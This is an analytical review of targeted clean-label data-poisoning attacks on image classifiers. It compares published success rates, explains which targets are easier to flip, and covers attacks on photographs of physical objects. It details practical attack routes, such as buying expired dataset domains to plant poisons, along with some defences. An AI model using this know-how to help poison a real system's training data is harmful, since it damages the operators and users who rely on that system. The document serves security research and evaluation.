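Attackers don't always control the image, although the objection assumes they do. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a developer who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The developer can't alter the app, so evasion is useless, but they may be able to poison the detector's training data. In the paper's description of the attack, the attacker, the target's owner and the classifier's operator are separate people. The attacker can read the target's features but can't change the target or its true label.

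For example, a seller might want a rival's product photograph to fail a marketplace's check for prohibited goods. The photograph is public, so the seller can copy it, and the rival will upload it without prompting. The seller cannot add a perturbation or a trigger to the uploaded file.

Bob and Mallory can also be the same person, as Suciu and colleagues allow. This includes attackers who can choose an image but can't edit it. Suppose an archive accepts only files that match its records, and checks them with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes when any part of the file changes. A submitter can choose a picture from the records, but adding an adversarial perturbation would change the hash, and the archive would reject the file. The check is close to ideal for an exact-image attack, because it guarantees that the file arrives exactly as the attacker knew it, at least until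 the classifier resizes it.

When an official takes the photograph, the applicant can't edit the file, and the official can tell them to take off their sunglasses, which removes the trigger that worked for Chen, Liu and colleagues. The picture is also new, so if a model classifies it on the spot, the applicant needs an object-level attack on their own face. An exact-image attack is possible only if the office stores the picture and later gives the same file to a model, after the applicant has obtained a copy and the victim has trained on the poison.

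In *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Guo and Liu set three conditions for a practical attack: it leaves the query unaltered (which they call "clean-test"), it uses clean labels, and it requires no knowledge of the victim's model or training data. Their attack, BlackCard, is designed to meet all three. The attacker takes a public network, trains it to give the target image the wrong label, and then uses it to craft the poison. Because this procedure starts from the target image, an attack can be clean-test and still require a copy of the query in advance. It therefore doesn't help someone whose picture an official has yet to take.

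### What restricting the attacker does

Suciu and colleagues built a framework for describing how much an attacker knows and controls. They call it FAIL, after its four dimensions:

- **Features:** which parts of the input the attacker can read. An image classifier's features may be pixels, and a malware detector's may include the permissions an app requests.
- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the victim's learning method and model.
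- **Instances:** which of the victim's training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change. In evasion these belong to the query, and in poisoning they belong to the planted examples.

They then restricted one dimension at a time. Their poisoning attack, StingRay, starts from examples that already have the desired label and lie close to the target in feature space, and alters them slightly to resemble the target more. For the image classifier, they chose 100 target pictures from CIFAR-10 and created up to 64 poisons for each. For comparison, they applied the same restrictions to an evasion attack on a handwritten-digit classifier.

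The table gives the share of attempts that fooled the victim when the attacker carried out every attempt. Each range covers different degrees of the same restriction.

| What the attacker lacks | Poisoning an image classifier | Poisoning a malware detector | Altering a query to a digit classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | 50% | 80% |
| Some features | 67–74% | 5–13% | 3–7% |
| The exact algorithm | 68–72% | 42–48% | 10–20% |
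| Some or all training examples | 68–76% | 24–39% | 18–19% |
| Leverage over some features | 72–79% | 32% | 4–80% |

If the attacker carries out only the attempts that work on their own surrogate model, the success rate for image poisoning with full knowledge is 70% instead of 74%. The columns come from different data and models, so figures are best compared within a column. In these experiments, image poisoning worked almost as well when the attacker knew little about the victim, but most of the evasion attempts failed. That weakens the claim that altering the query is always easier than poisoning. An attacker who can edit the query but knows little about the model may need many tries, and not every system allows them.

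Evasion succeeded less often when more of the query image was protected from changes. The attack worked 80% of the time when the attacker could change 62% of the image, 34% when they could change 41%, and 4% when they could change only 18%. Suciu and colleagues give the example of a watermark that lets the operator check a region of the image. Such protection doesn't affect poisoning, because the poisoner doesn't alter the query image.

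To restrict features, they cut the border off the pictures the attacker worked with, while the victim used the complete pictures. At least two thirds of the image poisonings still worked, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need every pixel of the target. But the remaining pixels were exact and in their original positions, which would not be true of a cropped and enlarged copy from a social network.

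The set-up also favoured the poisoner in other ways. The victim updated an already trained network on batches of 32 pictures. The researchers poisoned 4, 16 or all 32 of them and kept whichever proportion worked best. An attacker who posts pictures on the web can't arrange for them to arrive in the same batch. In every run, the attacker also had a view of the target. FAIL describes what the attacker can read and change, but has no dimension for whether they can foresee the query or who will submit it.

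Poisoning reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 97% of its clean value. Suciu and colleagues found that the loss came from other test pictures that resembled the target and also received the wrong label. They conclude that the boundary between attacking one image and attacking a class is fine and hard to locate, even with complete knowledge. This spillover might help an attacker who has an imperfect copy of the target, but it may also make an attack on one file easier to notice.

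### Getting the poison into the data

It is still unclear how the attacker would get write access to the training data. Among the respondents surveyed by Grosse and colleagues who kept their finished training data closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no data from public sources. But 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources, where an outsider might alter it before they collect it. Grosse and colleagues also criticise poisoning research for assuming that attackers control 10–30% of the training data, which was rare in their sample. That criticism hardly applies to exact-image attacks, most of which poisoned 1% or less of the data.

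Carlini and colleagues show how an outsider could get that much into the large public datasets. LAION-400M and similar collections distribute links and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the linked domains have since expired, and anyone who buys one can choose which pictures later developers download from it. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. The attacker can put a completely different picture under an old caption, so they don't need to disguise the poison as a clean-label attacker must.

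Carlini and colleagues bought domains from ten datasets and measured the traffic without serving any poison. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had already used the method. One domain in one dataset fitted the pattern, but its new owner was returning advertisements. Six of the ten datasets now include hashes, as the researchers recommended, so that a developer can reject a picture that has changed.

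They then simulated an attack on one particular image. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the data, that had suitable captions and were hosted on domains that would have cost at most $1,000 in total. A model trained on the altered data gave the target image the chosen wrong label in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter classify the image as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time. This second kind of attack would suit the seller who wants a rival's photograph blocked. But buying a domain gives the attacker no influence over what anyone later submits to the trained model, and Carlini and colleagues' threat model doesn't specify who would submit the target image.

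## How much success depends on which image is the target

Published success rates for exact-image attacks are averages over many targets, and they can overstate the chance of success on one particular photograph. The experimental conditions may have favoured the attack, or the photograph may be harder to attack than most.

### Why the early success rates were not comparable

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues repeated several well-known attacks under the same conditions. Two of them, feature collision and convex polytope, were exact-image attacks. The convex polytope attack, developed by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space.

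The original papers used different networks, training settings and limits on how far an attacker could change a picture. The convex polytope attack could change each pixel value by up to 25.5 out of 255. Feature collision had no fixed limit, and the benchmark paper shows a poisoned cat that nobody would recognise as one. The choice of targets was also narrow. Most feature-collision trials tried to get airplanes labelled as frogs, and all the convex polytope trials tried to get frogs labelled as ships. Each experiment had only 30 trials in one paper and 50 in the other, each time on the same trained models.

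Schwarzschild and colleagues first kept the conditions close to the original ones, but in each of 100 trials they randomly chose the target, the wrong label and the images to alter. They then changed one condition at a time.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Near-original conditions, random targets | 92% | 88% |
| Only the original pair of classes | 80% | 83% |
| Common training settings, with random crops and flips | 51% | 19% |
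| Earlier layers trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Victim's network differs from the surrogate | 4% | 16% |
| Target image mirrored after the poisoning | 7% | 40% |

The pair of classes had one of the smaller effects in the table, although they write that success changes dramatically with it. The training settings and the attacker's knowledge of the network mattered far more. For the convex polytope attack, the five-point difference is within sampling error. Random pairs were slightly easier to attack than the original ones, so the earlier papers had not picked unusually easy classes.

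The test with mirrored images shows that these poisons depend closely on one specific image file. However, the victim models had not trained on flipped pictures, so they were less likely than most modern classifiers to treat a picture and its mirror image alike.

The size of the training set can change which attack works better, even when the poisoned share stays at 1%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept that share fixed and enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 images, feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while the convex polytope attack's fell from 100% to 26%.

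### One test for every attack

Their benchmark fixes these choices. A fixed random seed selects the targets, so they are the same for every attack, and no pixel value may change by more than 8 out of 255. In the transfer test, the victim takes a frozen network trained on other pictures and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the from-scratch test, the victim trains a whole network on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. The attacker always uses ResNet-18 as the surrogate, while the victim uses ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 or VGG11.

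| Attack | Transfer, same network | Transfer, other networks | From scratch, average of three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| *Bullseye Polytope* | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

Gradient matching alters images so that training on them has a similar effect to training on the mislabelled target. It was the only one of these attacks that often worked against models trained from scratch, succeeding in 45% of trials when the attacker and victim both used ResNet-18. Geiping and colleagues reported 90% for the same network and budget, but they tested only ten targets and allowed pixel changes twice as large, so the choice of targets can't account for the whole difference.

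Chen and colleagues later ran their own attack in the from-scratch test. It resembles gradient matching but accounts for the size of the gradients as well as their direction.

| Attack | Surrogates | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNet-V2 | Victim: VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bullseye Polytope* | – | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Gradient matching | 1 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching | 4 | 55% | 37% | 7% |
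| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 52% | 42% | 20% |
| Chen and colleagues | 4 | 61% | 57% | 19% |

The first three rows match figures already published by Schwarzschild and colleagues or by Geiping and colleagues, so Chen and colleagues probably copied them instead of repeating the experiments. With 100 targets, each rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the lead of 52% over 45% is weak evidence that the newer attack is better on ResNet-18, though its advantage on VGG11 is clearer.

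Every gradient-matching attack in the table does much worse against VGG11, mostly because the attacker designed the poisons for a different network. When Geiping and colleagues made poisons with six surrogates, two of each design, the success rate on VGG11 rose to 35%, so VGG11 isn't a safe choice.

### Two attacks with the same average

The benchmark trains one victim model per target for each network. This gives a fair average success rate, but it cannot show whether an attack would succeed again on the same target with a newly trained model.

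An attack with a 50% success rate might always work on half of the targets and never on the rest, or it might work half the time on every target. A test with 100 targets and one victim model for each would produce about 50 successes in either case, so it couldn't distinguish the two.

Eight victims per target are enough to distinguish the two attacks. The first succeeds on all eight victims for half of the targets and on none for the others. The second succeeds on all eight or none for about 0.8% of targets (2 × (1/2)⁸).

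An attacker would also use the two attacks differently. If the victim retrains three times on the same poisoned data, the second attack has an 87.5% chance of working at least once on any given target. The first attack has no chance on half of the targets, however often the victim retrains. But an attacker using it can learn a lot by testing the poison on a surrogate model first, because the outcome depends on the image and not on luck.

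Real results look more like a mixture weighted toward the first attack. Xu and colleagues applied gradient matching to 100 airplane pictures from CIFAR-10, trying all nine wrong labels for each picture and training eight victim models for each combination of picture and label. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the 900 combinations succeeded all eight times, and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. If every combination had had a 78.94% chance of success each time, only about 15% would have succeeded all eight times and about 1% would have succeeded less than 40% of the time.

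To measure the strongest threat, Xu and colleagues used a white-box setting, in which the attacker knew the training data, the network and the training procedure, but not the random starting parameters. The variation therefore can't come from the attacker guessing the victim's network wrongly, as it could in the VGG11 tests.

### Predicting which images are hard

Xu and colleagues propose four measures of how hard a target is. None of them requires an attack. The first, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of checks during clean training in which the model gives the target its correct label:

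$$\mathrm{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\}.$$

Here $f_{m,n}$ is the model from training run $m$ after $n$ passes through the data, and $y_t$ is the correct label. For CIFAR-10, each image's score comes from 4,000 predictions (100 runs of 40 passes each). An EPA near 1 means the model learned the image early and kept classifying it correctly.

The second measure, the dominant prediction score (DPS), works without the correct label. It counts how often the model gives its most frequent answer:

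$$\mathrm{DPS}=\max_y\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y\}.$$

EPA and DPS usually agree for images with a high DPS. Among the 20% of images with the highest DPS, the model's most frequent answer was correct for 99.55%. The exceptions are images that the model keeps getting wrong in the same way, which have a high DPS but a low EPA.

Neither measure depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. For that, Xu and colleagues define a poisoning distance. They start from a clean model with parameters $\theta_c$ and compute the gradient $g$ of the target's loss toward the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$. The distance is the smallest single step against this gradient that makes the model give that label:

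$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0: f_{\theta_c-\eta g}(x_t)=y_{\text{adv}}\}.$$

A computer can find $\delta$ by doubling the step until the label changes and then narrowing the range. This search takes 1.3 seconds for all nine wrong labels on one model, and it requires the model's parameters but not its training data. Because $\delta$ is a multiplier of the gradient, two pictures with equal $\delta$ may require the parameters to move by different amounts.

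The fourth measure estimates the poisoning budget needed to reach the parameters at the end of that step, $\theta_p=\theta_c-\delta g$. At those parameters, the clean training data would normally pull the model back. For training to settle there, the poison has to cancel that pull, and a theorem from earlier work gives a minimum budget:

$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle\theta_p,\,\bar g(\theta_p)\rangle}{\kappa_c},\,0\right\}.$$

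In this formula, $\bar g(\theta_p)$ is the average gradient of the clean training data and $\kappa_c$ is a constant set by the number of classes. An attack on the picture might succeed with less poison than this "poison budget lower bound", because parameters other than $\theta_p$ might also produce the wrong label and take less poison to reach. A budget above $\tau$ also does not guarantee success.

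### Why unstable images are easier to flip

Xu and colleagues suggest that a picture whose label keeps changing during clean training lies near a boundary between classes. To see why that helps the attacker, let $m(\theta)$ be the model's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one. If poisoning shifts the parameters by a small amount $v$, then

$$m(\theta+v)\approx m(\theta)+\nabla_\theta m(\theta)\cdot v,$$

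and the wrong label overtakes the correct one when the result falls below zero.

Suppose the margin $m$ varies between training runs in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A picture with an average margin of 1 gets the wrong label in about 16% of clean runs. If the poison lowers every margin by 2, that rises to 84%. A picture with an average margin of 5 would get the wrong label in only about one poisoned run in 700. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same small, consistent drop in margin can make the model mislabel one picture in most runs and another in almost none.

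A confident answer from the finished model doesn't mean that a picture is stable. In one comparison, the attack tried to get airplanes labelled as birds. Pictures with an average EPA of 0.925 had an average final confidence of 99.99% in the correct label, and the attack succeeded 90.5% of the time. Pictures with an average EPA of 0.996 had slightly lower confidence, 99.85%, but the attack succeeded only 46.8% of the time. This is probably because final confidence measures the margin at one set of parameters, not how much the margin changes when the parameters change.

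### How well the measures work

Xu and colleagues attacked the 50 test pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used eight victim models for each combination of picture and wrong label, for a total of 72,000 trials. For airplanes, the average success rate was 47.28% on the high-EPA pictures and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones.

A clean model's mistakes on some of the low-EPA pictures can't explain the gap. The model gives each picture only one label, so at most one of the nine attacks on it could succeed without poisoning. Subtracting that one in nine, or 11 percentage points, from the low-EPA success rate still leaves about 83%.

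The transfer experiments avoid this problem by including only pictures that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. *Bullseye Polytope* succeeded on 49.8% of the high-EPA pictures and 94.7% of the low-EPA ones, while feature collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%, respectively.

These comparisons use the pictures at the extremes, about 5% of each class at either end. EPA is much less useful for ordinary pictures. On 200 randomly chosen pictures from one class, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.144, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. For DPS the correlation was −0.095, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. Both measures predicted the success of *Bullseye Polytope* better, with correlations of −0.511 for EPA and −0.390 for DPS.

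Success also depends on which wrong label the attacker chooses. Gradient matching succeeded 67% of the time on ships with the hardest label and 93% with the easiest. When Xu and colleagues compared the hardest and easiest labels for each class, the average poisoning distance was larger for the harder label in eight of ten classes, and so was the average minimum budget. For horses, both were smaller for the harder label. The values for individual pictures overlap heavily, so the measures are better at ranking groups than at predicting the result for one picture.

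A larger budget raised success on hard targets only slightly. In a test on ten high-EPA pictures, success rose from 63.8% at a budget of 1% to 72.5% at 5%. For ten low-EPA pictures, a budget of 0.1% was enough for a 70% success rate.

The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In three of four comparisons, the pictures with the lowest EPA were the hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training pictures per class, which makes predictions during training noisy. The larger number of labels may also matter, since the model's prediction for a picture can change often without changing to the label the attacker wants. Nobody has yet found a measure that works on larger datasets, so for now EPA is mainly evidence that some pictures are harder to attack than others, not a dependable way to choose targets.

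### The worst case for whom?

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should report success on the hardest targets, because security requires attention to the worst case. Success on these targets, which are the attacker's worst case, is the right figure for judging whether an attack works on any picture the attacker might be given. But a defender's worst case is the easiest target, especially if the attacker has a thousand forbidden pictures and needs only one to pass a filter. Xu and colleagues accept this when they advise defenders to protect the low-EPA pictures first.

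An attacker who wants to block a rival's product photograph can't switch to an easier target. Such photographs tend to be sharp and centred on the product, so a classifier may well learn them early and classify them consistently. If so, the average success rate over random targets will overstate this attacker's chances.

### How many targets are enough?

Even if an average is the right figure, a small experiment may estimate it poorly. Suppose an attack succeeds on 49 of 50 randomly drawn targets, with one victim for each. A Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates compatible with such a count. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, it is

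$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here $\hat p=0.98$ and $n=50$, which gives 0.946 ± 0.051, or 89.5% to 99.6%. The attack might therefore fail on one target in ten, and those could be pictures on which it never works.

For the eight successes in ten targets that Geiping and colleagues reported on ImageNet, the interval runs from 49% to 94%.

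Training more victim models on the same targets improves the estimate of the success rate less than the number of trials implies. Geiping and colleagues' 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 came from ten targets with eight victims each. If those were 80 independent trials, the lower confidence limit on the success rate would be 95%. If each target either always succeeds or always fails, there are only ten independent results, and the limit is 72%. Their own figures suggest that results do cluster by target, because the 32.5% success rate against cropping and flipping that the attacker had not anticipated had a standard error of 12.27 points, more than twice what 80 independent trials would produce.

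The interval also applies only to the population from which the researchers drew the targets. If the 50 targets were random CIFAR-10 airplanes, it estimates the average success rate over CIFAR-10 airplanes, at the same poisoning budget and with the same kind of victim model. It does not apply to product photographs or passport pictures, or specifically to the airplanes that a clean model classifies most consistently.

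## One physical object photographed from many sides

An attack on a physical object has to work on photographs that don't exist when the attacker makes the poison. Koh and Liang's experiment with 30 pictures of a dog couldn't test this, because they used all 30 to make the poison. Two later papers gave the attacker a few photographs of a car and tested the attack on other photographs of the same car.

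### Aiming at the average view

In its basic form, *Bullseye Polytope* is an exact-image attack. Like the convex polytope attack, it surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, but it places the target at their centre. The target is then less likely to end up outside them if the victim's features differ slightly from the surrogate's. In the multi-target mode, the attacker replaces the features of one target photograph with the average features of $m$ photographs of the same object:

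$$\min_{p_1,\dots,p_k}\;\Big\|\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi(p_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi(x_j)\Big\|_2^2.$$

The $x_j$ are the known photographs and the $p_i$ are the $k$ poisons. Each poison must stay close to an ordinary picture from the class whose label the attacker wants. The full attack sums a scaled version of this distance over several surrogate models.

Even a perfect match to the average guarantees very little about individual views. Let $s(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)+c$ again be the last layer's score, positive for the attacker's label, and suppose training gives every poison a positive score. Because the score is linear in the features, a perfect match gives

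$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}s(x_j)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}s(p_i)>0.$$

The known views then have a positive average score, so the model mislabels at least one of them, but it may label the others correctly. For example, scores of 4, 3, 1, −2 and −3 average 0.6, yet the model still labels the last two views correctly. A positive average also doesn't guarantee that the model will mislabel a new view.

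Aghakhani and colleagues tested the attack on a collection of photographs of 20 cars, each turned through a full circle and photographed every 3 to 4 degrees. They used the 14 cars that clean models classified with over 90% accuracy. They chose "frog" as the wrong label because choosing "ship", the models' most common natural mistake, would have inflated the success rate. The known views were evenly spaced, so with five of them no other photograph was more than 36 degrees from a known one.

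When the victim trained only the last layer, an attacker who knew five views of the object had a success rate of 49.56% on the unseen photographs, over 16 percentage points higher than with one known view. When the victim also adjusted the earlier layers, the gain was 12 points. The attacker used five poisons in every case, so using more photographs did not require more poisons. The results also imply that when only the last layer was trained, poisons made from one photograph worked on about a third of the unseen views. An attack aimed at one exact image can therefore affect other pictures of the same object, at least when the victim's features are fixed.

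### One known view when the victim trains from scratch

The attack is harder when the victim model learns its features while training on the poisoned data. Chen, Dutta and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?*, an earlier version of *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*. They used the same 20 cars, with just over 100 photographs of each, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels to match CIFAR-10. They trained the victim models on CIFAR-10 with 1% of its images poisoned. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

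At first, the attacker had one view of a car. Gradient matching, the attack from *Witches' Brew*, then worked mainly on photographs taken from nearby angles. A likely reason is that a training step on the poisons helps the attack only on photographs whose gradients point in roughly the same direction as the one the attacker matched. If the camera has moved only a few degrees, the new photograph's gradient is probably close enough for the step to help. A photograph of the other side of the car shows different shapes, so its gradient may point in another direction, and the step may do little or even raise the attacker's loss.

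### Ten known views

Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker ten views and held out the rest for testing. They averaged the gradients of the known views and compared four ways of making poisons. The feature-collision attack matches average features, as in the multi-target mode of *Bullseye Polytope*. The cosine loss matches only the direction of the gradients. The Euclidean loss minimises the distance between them, which depends on direction and size. The fourth method, their own, multiplies these two losses.

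| Victim network | No poison | Feature collision | Cosine loss | Euclidean loss | Product loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small five-layer network | 0.00% | 47.75% | 30.38% | 75.43% | 76.48% |
| VGG11 | 0.67% | 15.40% | 75.15% | 77.30% | 84.44% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.11% | 28.00% | 82.40% | 87.29% | 90.13% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.64% | 45.93% | 67.03% | 68.09% | 81.87% |
| Average | 0.6% | 34.27% | 63.74% | 77.03% | 83.23% |

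In these tests, the attacker knew the victim's network design but not its random starting parameters. Clean models gave the attacker's label to at most 1.11% of the photographs, so almost none of the successes can be natural mistakes.

The gain of 19.49 that Chen and colleagues claim over the older cosine loss is in percentage points (from 63.74% to 83.23%). More than half of it comes from the small network, where success rose by 46 points. The average gain on the other three networks was under 11 points. The product loss beats the plain Euclidean loss by 6.2 points on average, but by only about one point on the small network.

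On ResNet-18, the cosine loss already worked on 82.40% of held-out views. With only one known view, it had worked mainly near that view, so the extra photographs probably mattered more than the new loss for this network. Geiping and colleagues, by contrast, found a sharp drop when one poison targeted several unrelated images. Different views of one car evidently have enough in common for the same poison to work on many of them.

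Each figure in the table averages ten random combinations of a car and a wrong label, with eight victim models trained for each. As with single images, the average doesn't show whether the failures are spread over all the cars or concentrated in a few. An attacker who owns one of the cars would want to know this.

### Why the size of the gradient matters

The poisoned pictures keep their correct labels, and the model learns to classify them well, so their gradient is small. The gradient of a car with the wrong label is large because the model gives that label a low probability. The cosine loss ignores this difference in size, so the poison's gradient can point in exactly the right direction and still have a very weak effect on each training step.

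For a photograph that the attacker has never seen, write its gradient toward the wrong label as

$$g(x)=g_t+\delta,$$

where $g_t$ is the average gradient of the known views and $\delta$ is the difference. Now compare two poisons whose gradients, $g_{\text{small}}$ and $g_{\text{large}}$, make the same angle with $g_t$ but differ in length. By the first-order estimate for gradient matching, the larger one lowers the new photograph's loss by more if

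$$\langle g_t+\delta,\;g_{\text{large}}-g_{\text{small}}\rangle>0.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this holds whenever

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{\langle g_t,\;g_{\text{large}}-g_{\text{small}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{large}}-g_{\text{small}}\|_2}.$$

If both poison gradients point in the same direction, the right-hand side is $c\,\|g_t\|_2$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle they make with $g_t$. Chen and colleagues argue that $\|g_t\|_2$ is large and $c$ is close to 1, so the condition holds for photographs whose gradients differ considerably from those of the known views.

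For example, suppose $g_t=(10,0)$ and a new view has the gradient $(6,5)$. The difference has length 6.4, which is below 10, so the condition holds. With a step size of 0.1, a poison gradient of $(0.1,0)$ lowers the new view's loss by 0.06, while $(2,0)$ lowers it by 1.2. Both poison gradients point in the same direction, but only the larger is likely to change a label in a few steps.

The proof covers only one step of a training run. When the two poison gradients share a direction, the condition guarantees that a step in that direction helps on the new view, and a longer step then helps more. It doesn't guarantee that the loss falls far enough to change the label, or that views from the far side of the car meet the condition. The evidence that those views often do meet it comes from the held-out photographs.

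Minimising the Euclidean distance alone isn't enough either, because on larger networks it aligned the directions less well than the cosine loss did. The product loss aligned them about as well as the cosine loss while also reducing the distance. It adds little on a small network, possibly because an attacker there can bring the distance close to zero, which automatically aligns the directions.

The attacker also retrains the surrogate four times on the current poisoned data during the 250 steps of adjusting the poison, so that the gradients stay relevant to a model that has learned from the poison. Retraining raised the attack's success on the cars but lowered it in the single-image benchmark.

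### Editing the known photographs did not help

Collecting real views takes some effort, so an attacker might prefer to make artificial ones by augmentation (random changes to a picture, such as cropping and mirroring). When Chen and colleagues augmented the target photographs in the standard gradient-matching attack, its success rate fell. They suggest that the poison was partly wasted on variations that don't occur when a camera moves around an object.

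Ten real photographs of a car from different sides contain information that edited copies of one photograph can't supply. Cropping a picture of the car's front, for example, can't reveal its rear lights. Most cars are nearly symmetrical, so a mirrored view from the left resembles a view from the right, but a victim that mirrors its own training pictures already treats the two much alike, so the attacker gains little by adding mirrored copies.

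This result concerns edits to the target photographs. The attacker still needs to prepare for the fact that the victim may augment the training images.

### When the victim trains differently

The 90.13% success rate on ResNet-18 was measured when the attacker and the victim both used random crops and flips on the training images. When the attacker prepared for these changes but the victim did not make them, success fell to 33.57%. When neither used augmentation, it was 79.42%, so the mismatch caused most of the drop.

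Chen and colleagues report only this direction of mismatch for the cars. Developers often augment their training data, so an attacker is more likely to face a victim who uses augmentation the attacker has not prepared for. Geiping and colleagues found a similarly large drop in that case with single images. An attacker who is unsure of the victim's settings can't assume the most common ones and expect the published rate.

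The victim's network can matter even more. The table shows success rates for the product loss when the attacker makes the poison on one network and the victim trains another. LeViT-384 is the only one of the four with attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the picture. The last column leaves out the case where both use the same network.

| Attacker's surrogate | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNet-V2 | Victim: VGG11 | Victim: LeViT-384 | Average for other networks |
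|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 41% | 17% | 10% | 23% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 61% | 82% | 31% | 16% | 36% |
| VGG11 | 80% | 74% | 84% | 61% | 72% |
| LeViT-384 | 33% | 14% | 57% | 82% | 35% |

A poison made on ResNet-18, the usual surrogate in this research, has the highest success rate on ResNet-18 itself and the lowest on other networks. VGG11 is a much better choice for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's network. But the attack still depends on the victim's design, since poisons made on VGG11 succeeded only 41.03% of the time on a version of Swin, another network with attention layers.

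A victim can also process the training images before using them. Chen and colleagues tested three simple methods on ResNet-18:

| Processing | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.13% | 91.99% |
| Slight blur | 90.02% | 91.92% |
| Four brightness levels per colour | 2.48% | 89.28% |
| JPEG compression at quality 10 | 0.07% | 83.60% |

JPEG compression at quality 10 removed the attack entirely, since even a clean model gave the attacker's label to 1.11% of the photographs. But that is far harsher than the compression on most websites, and it lowered the victim's accuracy by more than eight points. Reducing the number of brightness levels was nearly as effective and lowered accuracy by less than three points. Neither test shows whether the attack survives when a website recompresses the poisoned pictures at moderate quality.

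The blur test doesn't show that the attack survives blurring. The blur's standard deviation was 0.1, and if that is in pixels, as is usual, each neighbouring pixel gets a weight of about $e^{-50}$ relative to the centre, so the picture hardly changes.

### From a turntable to a street

Both papers use the *Multi-View Car Dataset* from EPFL, a Swiss university. Its researchers photographed the cars at the 2008 Geneva motor show. The camera stood on a tripod while each car turned, and its focal length stayed fixed during each sequence. The pictures therefore cover rotation very well, but the camera's height and distance from the car hardly change. None of the pictures show a car at dusk or partly hidden behind a bus.

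The held-out views are also close to the known ones. If the ten known views in the second experiment were evenly spaced, every held-out photograph was within about 18 degrees of one of them. The pictures are 3.6 degrees apart, so about 20 of the 90 held-out photographs would be immediate neighbours of a known view, and at 32 × 32 pixels they may look almost identical to it. This is still a proper held-out test, but it mostly shows whether the poison works between known viewpoints.

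Videos collected by Xiang, Song and colleagues for research on tracking cars show some conditions missing from turntable photographs. Tyre smoke and motion blur obscure racing cars filmed by a moving camera, and snow or dust hides parts of other vehicles. The viewing distance and height also change. Most street photographs are less extreme, but they vary in the same ways, and a distant car may occupy only a small part of the picture.

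With the motor-show photographs, the model may have learned to mislabel one particular car, or any car under exhibition lights. The small drop in overall accuracy on ResNet-18, from 92.15% to 91.99%, doesn't show which, because CIFAR-10 contains few pictures like those from Geneva. Testing each poisoned model on the other 19 cars in the collection would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

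Chen and colleagues also tested the attack on their own photos of a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard, taken with different backgrounds and lighting. It succeeded 54.92% of the time. The objects differ from the cars, so the lower rate does not isolate the effect of background and lighting. It is still a better starting guess than the turntable's 90% for an object in ordinary surroundings, but it could be far off because it comes from only five objects.

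The researchers also tested the attack on ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 classes. Clean models assigned different views of some cars to different classes, such as "convertible" and "sports car", so the researchers chose five cars that the models labelled "sports car" from every side. On the complete ImageNet they ran only single trials, which can't give a success rate. These trials were realistic in one respect, because the victim trained for 120 passes through the data while the attacker's surrogate had trained for only 60.

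An attacker who owns the car might do better than the experiments, because they can take hundreds of photographs of it, including in rain and at night, instead of ten views from a tripod. More variety would make the known pictures more like the future ones, but it would also make it harder for each poison to work on all of them, because their gradients would have less in common. The turntable experiments can't show which effect would be larger. They are good evidence that a clean-label poison can keep working as an object turns, but weak evidence that it would work on most photographs people take in a street.

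### Faces and later work

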